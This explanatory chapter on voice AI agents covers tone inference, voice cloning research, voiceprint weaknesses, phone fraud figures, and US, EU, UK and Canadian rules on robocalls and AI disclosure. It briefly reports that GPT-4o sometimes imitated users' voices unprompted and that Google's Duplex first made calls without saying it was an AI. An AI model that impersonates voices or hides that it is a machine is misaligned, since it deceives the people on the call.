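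Voice analysis can also reveal more than a caller expects. *VoxSafeBench* asked models to guess personal attributes from a voice clip, and most of them rarely refused. Gemini 3 Flash put speakers in the right income group 52 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. That is too inaccurate to be useful to an honest business, but it could still tempt one that wants to set prices by what people can afford.

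But ignoring tone causes problems too. An agent that attends only to the words will give a child drilling instructions and congratulate someone who is close to tears. A speech-to-speech model also receives the tone whether or not the developer wants it to. A ban on inferring emotion would be easy to enforce against separate emotion detectors but hard to apply to a model with no separate step for emotion. It is more practical to limit what the agent does with the inference and how long the system keeps it.

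The agent should prefer responses that do no harm if it has misread the caller. It can slow down, use shorter sentences, or ask, "Would you like me to go through that again?" If the caller was in fact calm, this wastes only a few seconds. Telling someone "you sound angry" is riskier, because a caller who wasn't angry may become so. *EchoMind*'s reference reply to an older-sounding person who can't find their missed calls makes a similar mistake by addressing them as "honored elder". The useful adjustment was to explain the steps patiently, which doesn't require mentioning age. Benchmarks that reward a model for naming the cue may encourage this mistake.

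The caller's tone may change how the agent speaks, how carefully it checks that the caller has understood, and whether it offers a human. It shouldn't affect the price, the caller's eligibility or whether the agent believes them. Judgements of calm and emotional speakers are inconsistent, which is reason enough for that rule. Signs of immediate danger are an exception and can justify changing what the agent does as well as how it sounds.

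Suppose a trucker sounds desperate for work. An agent that speaks more patiently and repeats the terms is responding to his emotion. An agent that holds back a better offer because he is likely to accept a bad one is exploiting him. A sales agent that plays on a caller's fear is also exploiting the caller. A useful test is whether the company would willingly tell the caller exactly how it used their tone.

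The system should also discard the inference when the call ends, unless the caller has agreed to let the company keep it or there is a safety reason to keep it. A note such as "anxious, accepts quickly" would let every later agent take advantage of the caller because of one bad day. Callers should be able to turn the analysis off and still receive the same service. If the agent uses a speech-to-speech model, the developer may have to move the call to a cascade that passes on only the words to meet that request.

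## Cloned voices and recognising people by voice

Listeners use a voice to judge who is speaking and how the speaker feels. Recognising people by voice used to work well on the telephone because few people could imitate someone else convincingly. Software can now make a voice clone, synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, from a few seconds of recording. Developers therefore have to decide whose voice an agent may use and how far the agent should trust the voices it hears.

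### How a synthesiser copies a voice

A modern synthesiser is trained on recordings of many people, so to copy a new voice it needs only information about what makes that voice distinctive. One method uses a speaker encoder, a model that converts a recording into a list of numbers called a speaker embedding. The synthesiser then reads any text aloud in a voice that fits those numbers. The other method gives the synthesiser a recording and its transcript as an example to follow, which keeps more of the person's prosody.

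The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Its fastest version produces the first sound in 97 milliseconds, so a clone can take part in a live conversation. The team released the model openly, so people can run it on their own computers, where no provider checks whose voice they are copying.

### Can listeners tell?

Whether a voice sounds human and whether it sounds like a particular human are separate questions, and clones do well on both.

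In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to make the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire in 2024. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who didn't know that some clips were synthetic, and asked whether both came from the same person. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners the same question, using interviews and podcasts with 100 public figures and clones of their voices from a newer system. The table shows how often listeners answered "same person".

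| What listeners heard | 220 volunteers (median listener) | 100 public figures (all responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

In both studies, a clone did only somewhat worse than a second genuine recording. Clones and real recordings both look less convincing in the newer study. The public figures in it were speaking on different occasions, and a person's voice changes with the setting.

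In 78 percent of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener couldn't name the speaker, so the results don't show how easily a clone would fool someone who knows the speaker well. There is less evidence on familiar voices. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants heard a clone of the voice of a professor they knew and judged it correctly only 37 percent of the time.

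Listeners find it harder still to say whether a voice is human. In the ElevenLabs study, a second group, of 300 listeners, correctly labelled 61 percent of clones and 67 percent of real voices, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They did better with longer and unscripted clips. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners called clones human almost as often as real voices. The figures were 58 and 62 percent among 50 listeners, and 70 and 72 percent in a repeat with 50 others. Listeners judged synthetic voices that weren't modelled on anyone to be human only about 40 percent of the time. The team had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which probably made the real people sound less human than they would on a call.

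Cloned voices are easier to spot when listeners can compare them directly with real speech. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), listeners heard Qwen3-TTS clones side by side with real speech and mistook the clone for the real speech in 27 or 36 percent of rounds, depending on the cloning method. The clones reproduced the voice but not the sounds around it, and they lacked natural changes in pace and emotional intensity. Someone answering the phone has no real recording to compare the voice with, and a poor line can hide most of these clues.

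Better clones may also be making people doubt real voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated an online game from 2021 in which players label clips as real or fake. Accuracy on fakes fell only from 73 to 71 percent, but accuracy on real speech fell from 73 to 64 percent. The new game used different recordings, so changing attitudes may not explain the whole drop. It had 1,768 players and 138 synthesis systems, and players caught only 61 percent of the fakes made by commercial systems. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.

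A short lesson in spotting fakes doesn't seem to help much either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 30 people received 12 minutes of training with labelled examples. Afterwards, their brain responses to real and synthetic speech began to differ, but they were barely better at telling the two apart.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) asked 22 listeners whether the voices reading scam scripts were human or synthetic. They were right 37.5 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The listeners relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the synthetic clips had these too. The study used only two human and two synthetic voices, so the score may reflect those clips more than people's general ability. Even so, the advice to "listen for a robotic voice" is out of date.

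### Two disputes from 2024

While testing GPT-4o, the speech-to-speech model behind the original Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI found that the model occasionally replied in a voice like the user's without being asked. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) calls these instances rare and unintentional. They probably happen because the model generates its reply as a continuation of audio that includes the user's voice, much as a cloning system imitates a sample recording.

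OpenAI trained the model to use only preset voices made with actors. It also added a classifier that compares the outgoing audio with the chosen voice as the model speaks, and blocks the output if they don't match. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the chosen voice, and 96 percent of its alarms in English were correct. The share of correct alarms would be lower in ordinary use, where imitation is much rarer than in a test set. OpenAI acknowledged that false alarms could cut off conversations in languages other than English.

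In the other case, the voice resembled that of the person who complained but was not cloned from it. Sky, one of ChatGPT's first five voices, reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the film *Her*. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives the timeline. Chief executive Sam Altman asked Johansson in September 2023 to become a sixth voice, and she declined. Sky launched later that month. Altman approached her again on 10 May 2024, three days before the company announced GPT-4o, and OpenAI paused the voice on 19 May. Fortune (2024) reported Johansson as saying that the company "reluctantly" agreed to the pause after her lawyers wrote to ask how it had made the voice.

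The records support OpenAI's claim that Sky was another actor's voice. According to The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, the Washington Post reviewed that actor's first voice test and found that her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. Her agent said OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or the film.

Even if the actor consented, the public may still hear someone else in her voice. In Tang and Groh's experiment, listeners took two different people of the same sex, age band and accent group for one person about a quarter of the time. A company can't avoid every resemblance, and an actor shouldn't lose work because she happens to sound like a star. But if a celebrity turns a company down and it then launches a similar voice, it should expect suspicion. It should play new voices to outside listeners before launch and ask whom they are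 reminded of. It should also keep casting records it can show to an independent reviewer, because publishing the actor's name would expose her, as it would have in OpenAI's case.

### Presets, consent and watermarks

GPT-Live still uses preset voices, and ChatGPT offers nine of them. OpenAI says that safeguards prevent the model from imitating a real person. Testers tried to make early versions clone voices and impersonate people. OpenAI reports that the model already followed its policies by default in these areas, but gives no figures.

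A business that wants a custom voice has to contact OpenAI's sales team about eligibility. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the company confirms that the speaker has agreed. A useful check would have the speaker read a new sentence that names the company and the purpose, so that nobody could submit a recording of an old interview. A clone could read the sentence too, so the provider also needs to confirm the speaker's identity in another way. The agreement should cover what happens when the speaker leaves the company and what the agent may say in that voice, since an employee who recorded opening hours hasn't agreed to have their voice used to collect debts.

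Watermarks can help people later find out where a recording came from. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, hides a signal in audio that software can detect but people can't hear. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI added it to supported GPT-Live audio from ChatGPT and the developer service. A public tool checks audio files for the signal, and developers can build the same check into their own products.

The watermark does very little for a person on a live call. They can't hear it, and the detection tool needs a file, so they would have to record the call and upload it while someone was pressing them to send money. Finding no watermark wouldn't show that the voice was real, because it could come from an open model or another company's product. Finding one would show that OpenAI's system produced the sound, but not who was using it or whether they were honest. Phone lines also discard part of the signal,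 and OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how well the watermark survives.

A phone company or handset could in principle run the check during the call, but it would need access to the audio of private conversations. Barrington and colleagues raise this concern about live detection in general. For now, watermarks are more useful to a newsroom or an investigator who already has the recording.

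### Why an agent shouldn't name a stranger

If someone holds up a phone in a café and asks the assistant who is talking at the next table, a correct answer would take away a stranger's anonymity without their knowledge. The same ability could reveal the identity of someone calling an abuse helpline or of a source talking to a journalist.

If the assistant answers incorrectly, it accuses the wrong person. Such errors are likely when it searches many voices. Engineers often describe a recognition system by its equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where it accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person. The best models in Tang and Groh's comparison had rates below 2 percent. Even at 1 percent, a search through 10,000 stored voices would produce about 100 false matches. Checking one claimed identity is much easier.

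OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify people by their voices, and the share of correct refusals rose from 83 to 98 percent. The model could still use what people said, such as repeating the name a speaker gave on a recording or attributing a famous quotation. The same rule is sensible for voice agents, though a household assistant may reasonably tell enrolled family members apart by voice, provided each has agreed and visitors stay unidentified.

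### A familiar voice as a password

Some banks and other companies check callers against a voiceprint, a stored set of measurements of the customer's voice. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that voices aren't unique imprints, although the name suggests a fingerprint. One person's voice varies from day to day, and different people can sound alike.

Cloning makes voice checks even weaker. Cloning systems and voice checks can both represent a speaker as an embedding, so a good clone tends to score well on what the check measures. Tang and Groh warn that a bank's system would probably accept clones, including some that a human listener would hear as another person. To catch those, they propose adding a second check trained on human judgements. That check would still miss clones that listeners hear as the real person, and it might reject many real customers, because listeners heard two genuine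 recordings of one person as different people 31 percent of the time.

A voice agent should never move money or reveal private information just because the caller's voice matches. If the voice doesn't match, the agent can run another check, but it shouldn't refuse the customer because of the mismatch, since they may have a cold.

The law also restricts collecting voiceprints. Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, before collecting a voiceprint, a private company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release, which can be electronic. The company may not sell the data, and it must publish a schedule for destroying it. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation or $5,000 over a reckless or intentional one. The Act exempts financial institutions covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which include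 most banks.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A call recording counts as biometric data only once someone processes it in a way that allows identification.

A spoken notice that "this call may be recorded" satisfies neither law. Before enrolling a caller's voiceprint, an agent should send a consent form to their phone and offer another way to prove who they are. These steps matter more for a voiceprint than for a password because a customer can't change their voice after a leak.

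### What cloned voices cost

The FBI's complaint centre counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports 22,364 complaints and more than $893 million in losses, about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of all losses. People over 60 lost $352 million to AI-related fraud, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

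Voice cloning accounts for an unknown part of this. Investment scams make up $632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and many of them use fake profiles or videos. Business payment fraud with AI-written emails or cloned voices cost more than $30 million. Scams involving a call from a relative in distress, the popular image of voice cloning, cost just over $5 million, according to PPC Land. The FBI cautions that its AI figures may be too low, which is plausible because few people recognise a clone.

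Most phone fraud doesn't need a cloned voice. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) attributes more than $2.9 billion in losses to call centres posing as technical support or government officials. The victim has never heard the supposed official before, so any confident voice is enough. Reported losses to impostor scams of every kind reached $3.5 billion in 2025, according to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency.

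The best defence is for the person to hang up and call back on a number they already had, which works whether or not the voice is cloned. The FTC (2026) gives the same advice about fake demands for road tolls, telling people to use a number or website they know is real and nothing from the message. Families can also agree on a question that a stranger couldn't answer from social media.

An honest agent should make this easy. When it calls on behalf of a bank, it should invite the customer to call the number on their card, and it should never ask them to read out a one-time code.

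Agents that answer calls need the same protection. Suppose a caller sounds like the trucker from the freight calls and asks for his payment to go to a new bank account. The agent should call the number already on file before changing anything, however familiar the voice or urgent the request.

Automatic clone detectors can add a warning, but they shouldn't be the only basis for deciding whether a voice is cloned. The detector in Müller and Choong's study was right 94.5 percent of the time overall, but only 84 percent of the time on one of the newer kinds of synthesis. If clones are rare among callers, most of a detector's alarms will be false, as with other live checks.

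### Cloning with the speaker's consent

Some callers with synthetic voices are who they say they are. People who have lost their speech can type into a device that speaks for them, and cloning can make it sound like their own earlier voice, as Lavan and colleagues note. It helps that cloning needs only a small amount of recording. Someone who knows that an illness will take their speech can record themselves in advance, but after a sudden stroke, an old voicemail may be the only recording available.

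*When voices can be cloned*, an article mainly about singers, describes research in which users of speech devices judged AI voices by whether they recognised themselves in them and whether the voices reflected their language and culture, as well as by likeness. A clone made from a recording in someone's second language could match their pitch and still feel wrong to them.

A phone line that rejects all synthetic speech would shut out people who rely on it to speak. If a detector flags a caller's voice as synthetic, the agent should switch to another identity check without accusing the caller of fraud, and allow extra time for typing.

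An agent that makes calls for a user should speak in a preset voice, even if the user has willingly cloned their own voice for it. Unlike a speech device, whose user chooses the words, the agent decides what to say. If it accepts a new appointment in a patient's voice, the receptionist will assume that the patient agreed to it. The patient's consent to the cloning doesn't protect the receptionist from that mistake.

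## Telephone law on artificial voices

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls made with "an artificial or prerecorded voice", so it applies to voice agents whether they use a preset voice or a cloned one. Congress had recorded sales pitches in mind and left much of the detail to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services.

For calls to mobile phones, the Act also covers autodialers. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) quotes the definition, which depends on "a random or sequential number generator". The Supreme Court read this narrowly in 2021, so software that works through a customer list usually isn't an autodialer. This helps companies whose employees speak on the calls, but not those that use a voice agent, because the Act covers calls with an artificial voice even if the agent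 dials one number once.

The Act covers only outgoing calls, as the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirms. A restaurant's agent can therefore answer the phone without prior consent. Calling a customer back is a new outgoing call, though a customer who asked for the callback has presumably consented to it.

### The New Hampshire robocall

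On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, was behind the calls and had paid a New Orleans magician to make the recording. The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

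The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, which a different law prohibits. He would have avoided that fine if he had used his own number, even with the same imitated voice. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls and had vouched for the displayed number, agreed to pay $1 million. State prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025.

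The fake Biden message was a recording that couldn't answer anyone, so it was plainly a "prerecorded voice". The Act less obviously covers speech that a model composes during the call. On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial voices under the Act. It also refused to exempt technology that claims to be the equivalent of a live agent. That refusal matters more for voice agents than what the ruling said about cloning, because under the ruling a company can't avoid the Act by showing that its agent listens and responds like a person.

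The ruling didn't ban AI calls. It made them subject to the same consent rules as older artificial voices.

### Which calls need consent

| Call made by a voice agent | Consent required by the FCC's rules |
|---|---|
| Marketing, to a mobile or home line | Written and signed, which can be electronic |
| Information, to a mobile or a hospital patient's room | Express, spoken or written |
| Information, politics or charity, to a home landline | None for up to three calls in 30 days |
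| Bank's fraud alert, to a mobile | None, within limits such as three messages per incident over three days |
| Emergency | None |
| Any subject, to a business landline | Generally none |

When a customer gives a business their phone number, the FCC generally treats that as consent to informational calls about the matter they gave it for. For marketing, the customer must sign an agreement that specifically authorises sales calls with an artificial voice, and the seller can't make signing a condition of purchase.

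Some exemptions suit short recorded messages better than conversations. Healthcare providers can make certain calls to mobiles without consent, including some follow-ups after a patient leaves hospital, but the calls should generally last no more than a minute. An agent that asks about symptoms and waits for answers will usually take longer, so a clinic should get consent when it books the operation.

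The distinction between mobiles and landlines also affects agents that make calls for a user. The Act doesn't require consent when an agent phones a restaurant's landline to book a table, but it does when the agent phones a plumber's mobile, and it's unclear whether advertising the number counts as consent to hear from a machine. The user may be the one liable. In 2015, the FCC found that the users of one messaging app were the callers because they chose whom to contact and when.

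Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, and a court can triple that if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. The total is not capped, so a company whose agent makes 10,000 calls without valid consent could owe $5 million, or $15 million if the court tripled the damages. The FCC can also impose fines. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) describes the fine of roughly $5.1 million that Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman had to pay for calls in 2020. The calls falsely warned voters in majority-Black areas about voting by mail, and the FCC fined the two men $4,500 for each of 1,141 unlawful calls.

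### What the agent has to say first

An artificial-voice message must identify the caller at the beginning, and a business must give its registered name. An agent that opens with "Hi, is that Maria?" and waits for a reply sounds more natural but risks breaking this rule. The agent must also give a phone number during or after the message. *Look Who's Calling* (2025) reports that the FCC proposed relaxing the phone number requirement in 2025.

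On a marketing call, the agent must offer a way to opt out by voice or key press within two seconds of identifying the business. If the person opts out, the system must add their number to the company's do-not-call list and end the call immediately, so the agent can't ask why or make one last offer.

None of these rules requires the agent to say that it is an AI, but in August 2024 the FCC proposed one that would. The proposal would define an AI-generated call as an outgoing call that uses "computational technology or other machine learning" to process language and produce a voice or text. Companies would have to mention AI calls when they ask for consent, and the agent would have to disclose at the start of every call that it uses AI. The FCC asked whether a special tone would also work, and whether people should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting other robocalls.

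The definition could cover even a simple appointment reminder read by a synthesiser. If every such call opened with an AI warning, people might stop noticing the warning on calls where a machine could deceive them.

The same proposal would protect disabled people who use synthetic voices. On a literal reading of the law, someone who types into a speech device to talk to a friend on a mobile phone is making an artificial-voice call. The FCC proposed exempting calls by people with speech or hearing disabilities from the consent and identification rules, provided the calls contain no advertising. It expected few such calls, mostly to friends and family, but asked whether scammers might abuse the exemption.

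The proposal still appears to be pending. Comments closed in October 2024, and the FCC's October 2026 changes to its robocall rules include neither the disclosure nor the exemption. Until the FCC acts, people who use speech devices have to rely on consent.

### "Don't call me again"

Until recently, people could withdraw consent in any reasonable way, including by saying so, and the company had up to ten business days to comply. A further rule, due to take effect on 31 January 2027, would have made one refusal cover every kind of robocall that needed consent. The FCC replaced both rules in an order released on 1 October 2026, which took effect on 25 November. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) quotes the adopted text.

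A company may now treat a refusal during an informational call as covering only that category of call. It may also choose one exclusive way to opt out and ignore requests made any other way, provided that it discloses the method clearly on the call. The method can be an automated voice or key-press system, a standard word such as "stop" in reply to a text, or a website or phone number. A company that chooses none of these must still accept any reasonable request.

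The FCC gave its reasons in the September draft of the order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). A customer who stops payment reminders may still want fraud alerts or notices about power outages. In a survey cited by the American Bankers Association, 62 percent of respondents worried that the broader rule would hurt them by making their bank stop all its messages. Consumer groups also supported opt-outs by category. But the National Consumer Law Center wanted companies to offer an automated way to stop everything at once, and the FCC left that question for further comment.

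Suppose a clinic has a patient's consent, its agent phones her, and she says, "Don't call me again."

| The call | Effect of her words under the FCC's rules |
|---|---|
| An unpaid bill, with no exclusive opt-out method | The clinic must stop its billing robocalls within ten business days, but may continue other informational ones |
| An unpaid bill, with a spoken opt-out as the exclusive method | The same, if her words reach the opt-out system |
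| An unpaid bill, with a website as the exclusive method, disclosed on the call | The clinic doesn't have to do anything |
| An offer of tooth whitening | The clinic must stop all its marketing robocalls |

Making people use a website to stop calls is hard to defend. Companies told the FCC that unusual requests need staff to process them, and some accused litigants of choosing ambiguous phrases so that automated systems would miss them. Those arguments made sense for a recording with a keypad menu. But a conversational agent can recognize "don't call me again", so it would be unreasonable for it to discuss a patient's bill in plain English and then send the patient to a website to stop the calls.

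The agent should therefore accept the request whatever method the company has chosen. It can ask one question about scope: "Shall I stop just the billing calls, or appointment reminders too?" If she hangs up or repeats her request, the clinic should stop all the calls, since the rule allows it to read the request more narrowly but doesn't require it to. The software should record the refusal outside the text model, in the list that the dialler checks, because the agent's apology won't prevent the next call.

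If the patient talks over the sentence about the website, a company that relies on an exclusive method will also struggle to show that it disclosed the method clearly, even if its transcript contains every word.

The order also widens the exemption for fraud alerts. Banks could previously use it only for numbers the customer had given them. According to the FCC draft, a bank may now also use a number from an authorised family member, from the customer's own call to the bank, or from another financial institution's records. This helps banks reach people quickly but makes the agent more likely to reach the wrong person, so the agent should confirm whom it is speaking to before mentioning an account.

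### The petition on political calls

On 31 August 2026, two months before the midterm elections, the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to let political callers call mobile phones with artificial voices without consent. The request covered noncommercial calls and expressly included AI-generated voices, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). Under the proposal, each caller could make three calls in 30 days and would have to stop within ten days of a refusal.

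Club for Growth argued that the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. Its president, David McIntosh, told the Associated Press that talking to voters deserves at least as much constitutional protection as parcel delivery calls, which the FCC already exempts from the consent rule. The strong constitutional protection of political speech partly supports his comparison, but a delivery company calls someone expecting a parcel, while any political group could call any voter.

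That is also why the three-call limit would do little. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, published by the National Consumer Law Center, points out that many campaigns and committees could each use the allowance. Twenty groups could make 60 calls to one voter in a month. A voter who objected in the last ten days of the campaign might get no relief before election day.

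Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that a waiver would weaken a major deterrent to deceptive calls. The earlier cases only partly support him. Even with a waiver, the FCC could have fined Kramer for the false caller ID, but its case against Wohl and Burkman depended on the lack of consent. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, also opposed the petition.

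The FCC didn't grant the petition during the comment period, which closed on 19 October. A spokesperson said the agency had no plans to move towards an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) still listed the petition as pending on 20 October, two weeks before the election.

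### Courts can disagree with the FCC

Following the FCC's rules doesn't fully protect a company from lawsuits. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that trial courts in these cases must interpret the Act for themselves. They should respect the FCC's view but don't have to accept it.

In February 2026, the federal Fifth Circuit appeals court held in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act allows spoken consent even for marketing calls, contrary to the FCC's rule requiring signed consent. The decision binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so a company that calls nationwide still needs signatures.

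The 2024 ruling on AI voices is probably safer in court, because a judge could conclude without the FCC's help that synthetic speech is artificial. A company could argue that Congress meant machines that deliver a fixed message, particularly for home lines, where the Act refers to using the voice "to deliver a message". But the Act's provision on mobiles contains no such phrase, and an automated call can disturb people even if the machine can answer questions.

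The exclusive opt-out rule looks more vulnerable. The Act doesn't specify how people withdraw consent, so courts have applied ordinary legal principles. In 2014, another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, held that people can withdraw consent orally unless a contract restricts them. A patient who told an agent to stop and kept getting calls could argue that her consent had ended, even if the FCC allowed the clinic to ignore her request. Honouring the request is cheaper for the clinic than risking damages of $500 to $1,500 a call.

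### Britain and Canada

In Britain, the *Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003* require prior consent for marketing calls from automated systems that dial a sequence of numbers and transmit "sounds which are not live speech". It would be risky for a company to base a sales campaign on the argument that an agent composing its words on the spot is speaking live. A single call that an assistant makes for its user isn't part of a sequence, and a call about an appointment isn't marketing, so neither needs consent under this rule.

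Canada's rules name synthesised voices, which avoids the argument about live speech. A company needs express consent to use automatic equipment for telemarketing with a recorded or synthesised voice. Other automated calls don't need consent, but they must identify the caller and keep to set hours. The penalty for a company can reach C$15,000 per violation. Both countries are therefore more permissive than the United States about unexpected informational calls to mobiles.

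### Recording and wiretap claims

Recording law applies to calls an agent answers as well as those it makes. US federal law generally allows one party to record a call without telling the other. California and about ten other states require everyone's consent, and California's Supreme Court has applied that rule to calls an out-of-state company recorded. Since an agent can't reliably tell where a mobile user is, it should follow the strictest rule on every call.

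Most voice agents also depend on outside companies, and callers have begun to sue those companies for eavesdropping. California's wiretap law allows damages of $5,000 per violation. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned businesses such as Verizon and Hulu alleged that Google used its call-centre software to eavesdrop on their calls. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a customer who had phoned a Domino's restaurant sued ConverseNow, whose AI agent had taken the call. Federal judges let claims in both cases go forward in 2025, without deciding whether the companies had broken the law.

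Courts disagree about the test. Some treat a vendor as the business's tool, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Others, including the court in *Ambriz*, ask whether the vendor is able to do so, for example to improve its own models. Voice-agent companies have a much harder time under the second test. That test also fits poorly with a case like *Taylor*, where the vendor's agent took the order itself rather than listening in on two other people. The caller's complaint still makes sense, because she thought she was dealing only with the restaurant.

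A cascade may send the same sentence to one company for speech recognition, a second for the reply and a third for speech synthesis, and a live check may add a fourth. The business should know what data each company keeps. Its contracts should forbid them from training on calls unless callers have agreed, and the technical settings should enforce the same limits, since a court may consider what a vendor was able to do with the calls.

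The agent also needs to give notice before the recording starts. The notice would be clearer if it named, or at least mentioned, the vendor that will receive the audio, since "This call may be recorded" doesn't disclose that. A clinic's agent could begin an informational call with "This is Northside Dental's AI assistant. We and our phone provider record calls. Say 'stop' at any time to end these calls." That takes about ten seconds at normal speed. If the person objects to the recording, the agent should turn it off or offer another way to deal with the clinic, and shouldn't treat their staying on the line as agreement.

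## Telling people that they are talking to an AI

In May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played a conference audience two recorded phone calls made by Duplex, an AI system that phoned businesses for users of Google's assistant. In one, Duplex used a woman's voice to book a haircut and said "mm-hm" while the salon worker looked for a free slot. It never said during the call that it was an AI. After critics called this deceptive, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. In demonstrations the next month, Duplex began calls by saying that it was an automated Google service and was recording.

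Google promised that Duplex would tell people they were talking to an AI, but developers also have to choose when and how an agent discloses this. It can do so in its first sentence or after a sale, say "AI" or something vaguer, and mention it once or every few minutes. If it calls someone on a user's behalf, it can name the user or not. It also needs an answer for anyone who asks whether they are talking to a machine.

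### The EU's rule

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required developers of AI systems that converse directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty to give notice of emotion recognition falls on the deployer instead. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from a deployer's duties, but it doesn't exempt the developer. If someone in Lyon has an agent phone her hairdresser, she has no duty to disclose anything herself, but the developer must have built the agent to disclose that it is an AI.

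Under the European Commission's non-binding July 2026 guidelines, a voice agent on the phone should say explicitly at the start that it is an AI. One clear notice is usually enough, but each new person on the call needs their own, so if a receptionist hands the phone to a colleague, the agent should tell the colleague too. The Commission expects reminders in riskier conversations, such as those about health, money or a complaint, and those with children or older people.

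A developer can leave out the notice if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission interprets this narrowly and says the average member of the likely audience should have almost no doubt. The more human a voice sounds, the less obvious the AI is, and a person who knows that voice agents exist may still not recognise one. The exception also doesn't cover a system open to a general public that includes people who would find the AI harder to recognise, such as children or people with cognitive disabilities. A code-review chatbot for professional programmers qualifies for the exception, but a clinic's phone line almost certainly doesn't.

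Another exception lets police use an undercover AI agent without disclosing it, if the law authorises this. But people who call a hotline to report a crime must be told that they are talking to an AI.

An agent that acts for someone must also disclose who that is. The Commission applies this to agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things, including when they talk to an employee of a business. "I'm calling for a client" would probably not be enough. This reduces privacy, because a person can phone a shop to ask about prices without giving a name, and the Commission's wording does not clearly allow an agent to do the same.

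The European Commission explains that the EU gave developers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the content those systems generate, but no extra time to start telling people that they are talking to an AI. An inaudible watermark such as SynthID doesn't count as telling them.

### Three American states

In the United States, the FCC's proposal to require disclosure on outgoing AI calls is still pending, so the rules come mainly from the states. The table compares three state laws as of the end of 2025.

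| | California's bot law (2018) | Utah's AI Policy Act (2024, amended 2025) | Maine's chatbot law (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a company must disclose | When it would otherwise be using a bot to deceive someone about what it is, in order to sell something or influence a vote | When a consumer clearly asks, or when a licensed professional uses AI in a high-risk conversation | When a reasonable consumer could take the bot for a human |
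| Phone calls | Probably not covered, because the law concerns bots online | Covered | Covered, because the definition includes spoken conversation |
| An AI makes a sales call without disclosing, and the customer never asks | Probably no violation | Usually no violation | A violation if the AI could pass for human |

California's law defines a bot as an automated online account, which fits a fake social media profile much better than a phone call. A separate California law on automatic dialling machines, amended in 2024, requires a live person to introduce the call and tell the recipient if the recording that follows uses an artificial voice. Legislators wrote that law for recorded messages, and it is unclear how it applies to an agent that composes its words during the call.

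Utah has relaxed its rules since 2024. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the original act required any consumer-facing bot to disclose that it was an AI when asked, and bots in licensed occupations to do so without being asked. It also barred companies from arguing in their defence that the bot, not the company, had made a misleading statement. The 2025 amendment kept the duty to disclose when asked but required unprompted disclosure only in high-risk conversations, such as those in which an AI collects health details and gives advice on an important decision.

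Maine's test is the closest to the EU's, but it protects consumers, and the other two laws also deal mainly with companies that sell to the public. None of the three clearly protects a receptionist who takes a call from someone's personal agent, as the salon worker did in 2018.

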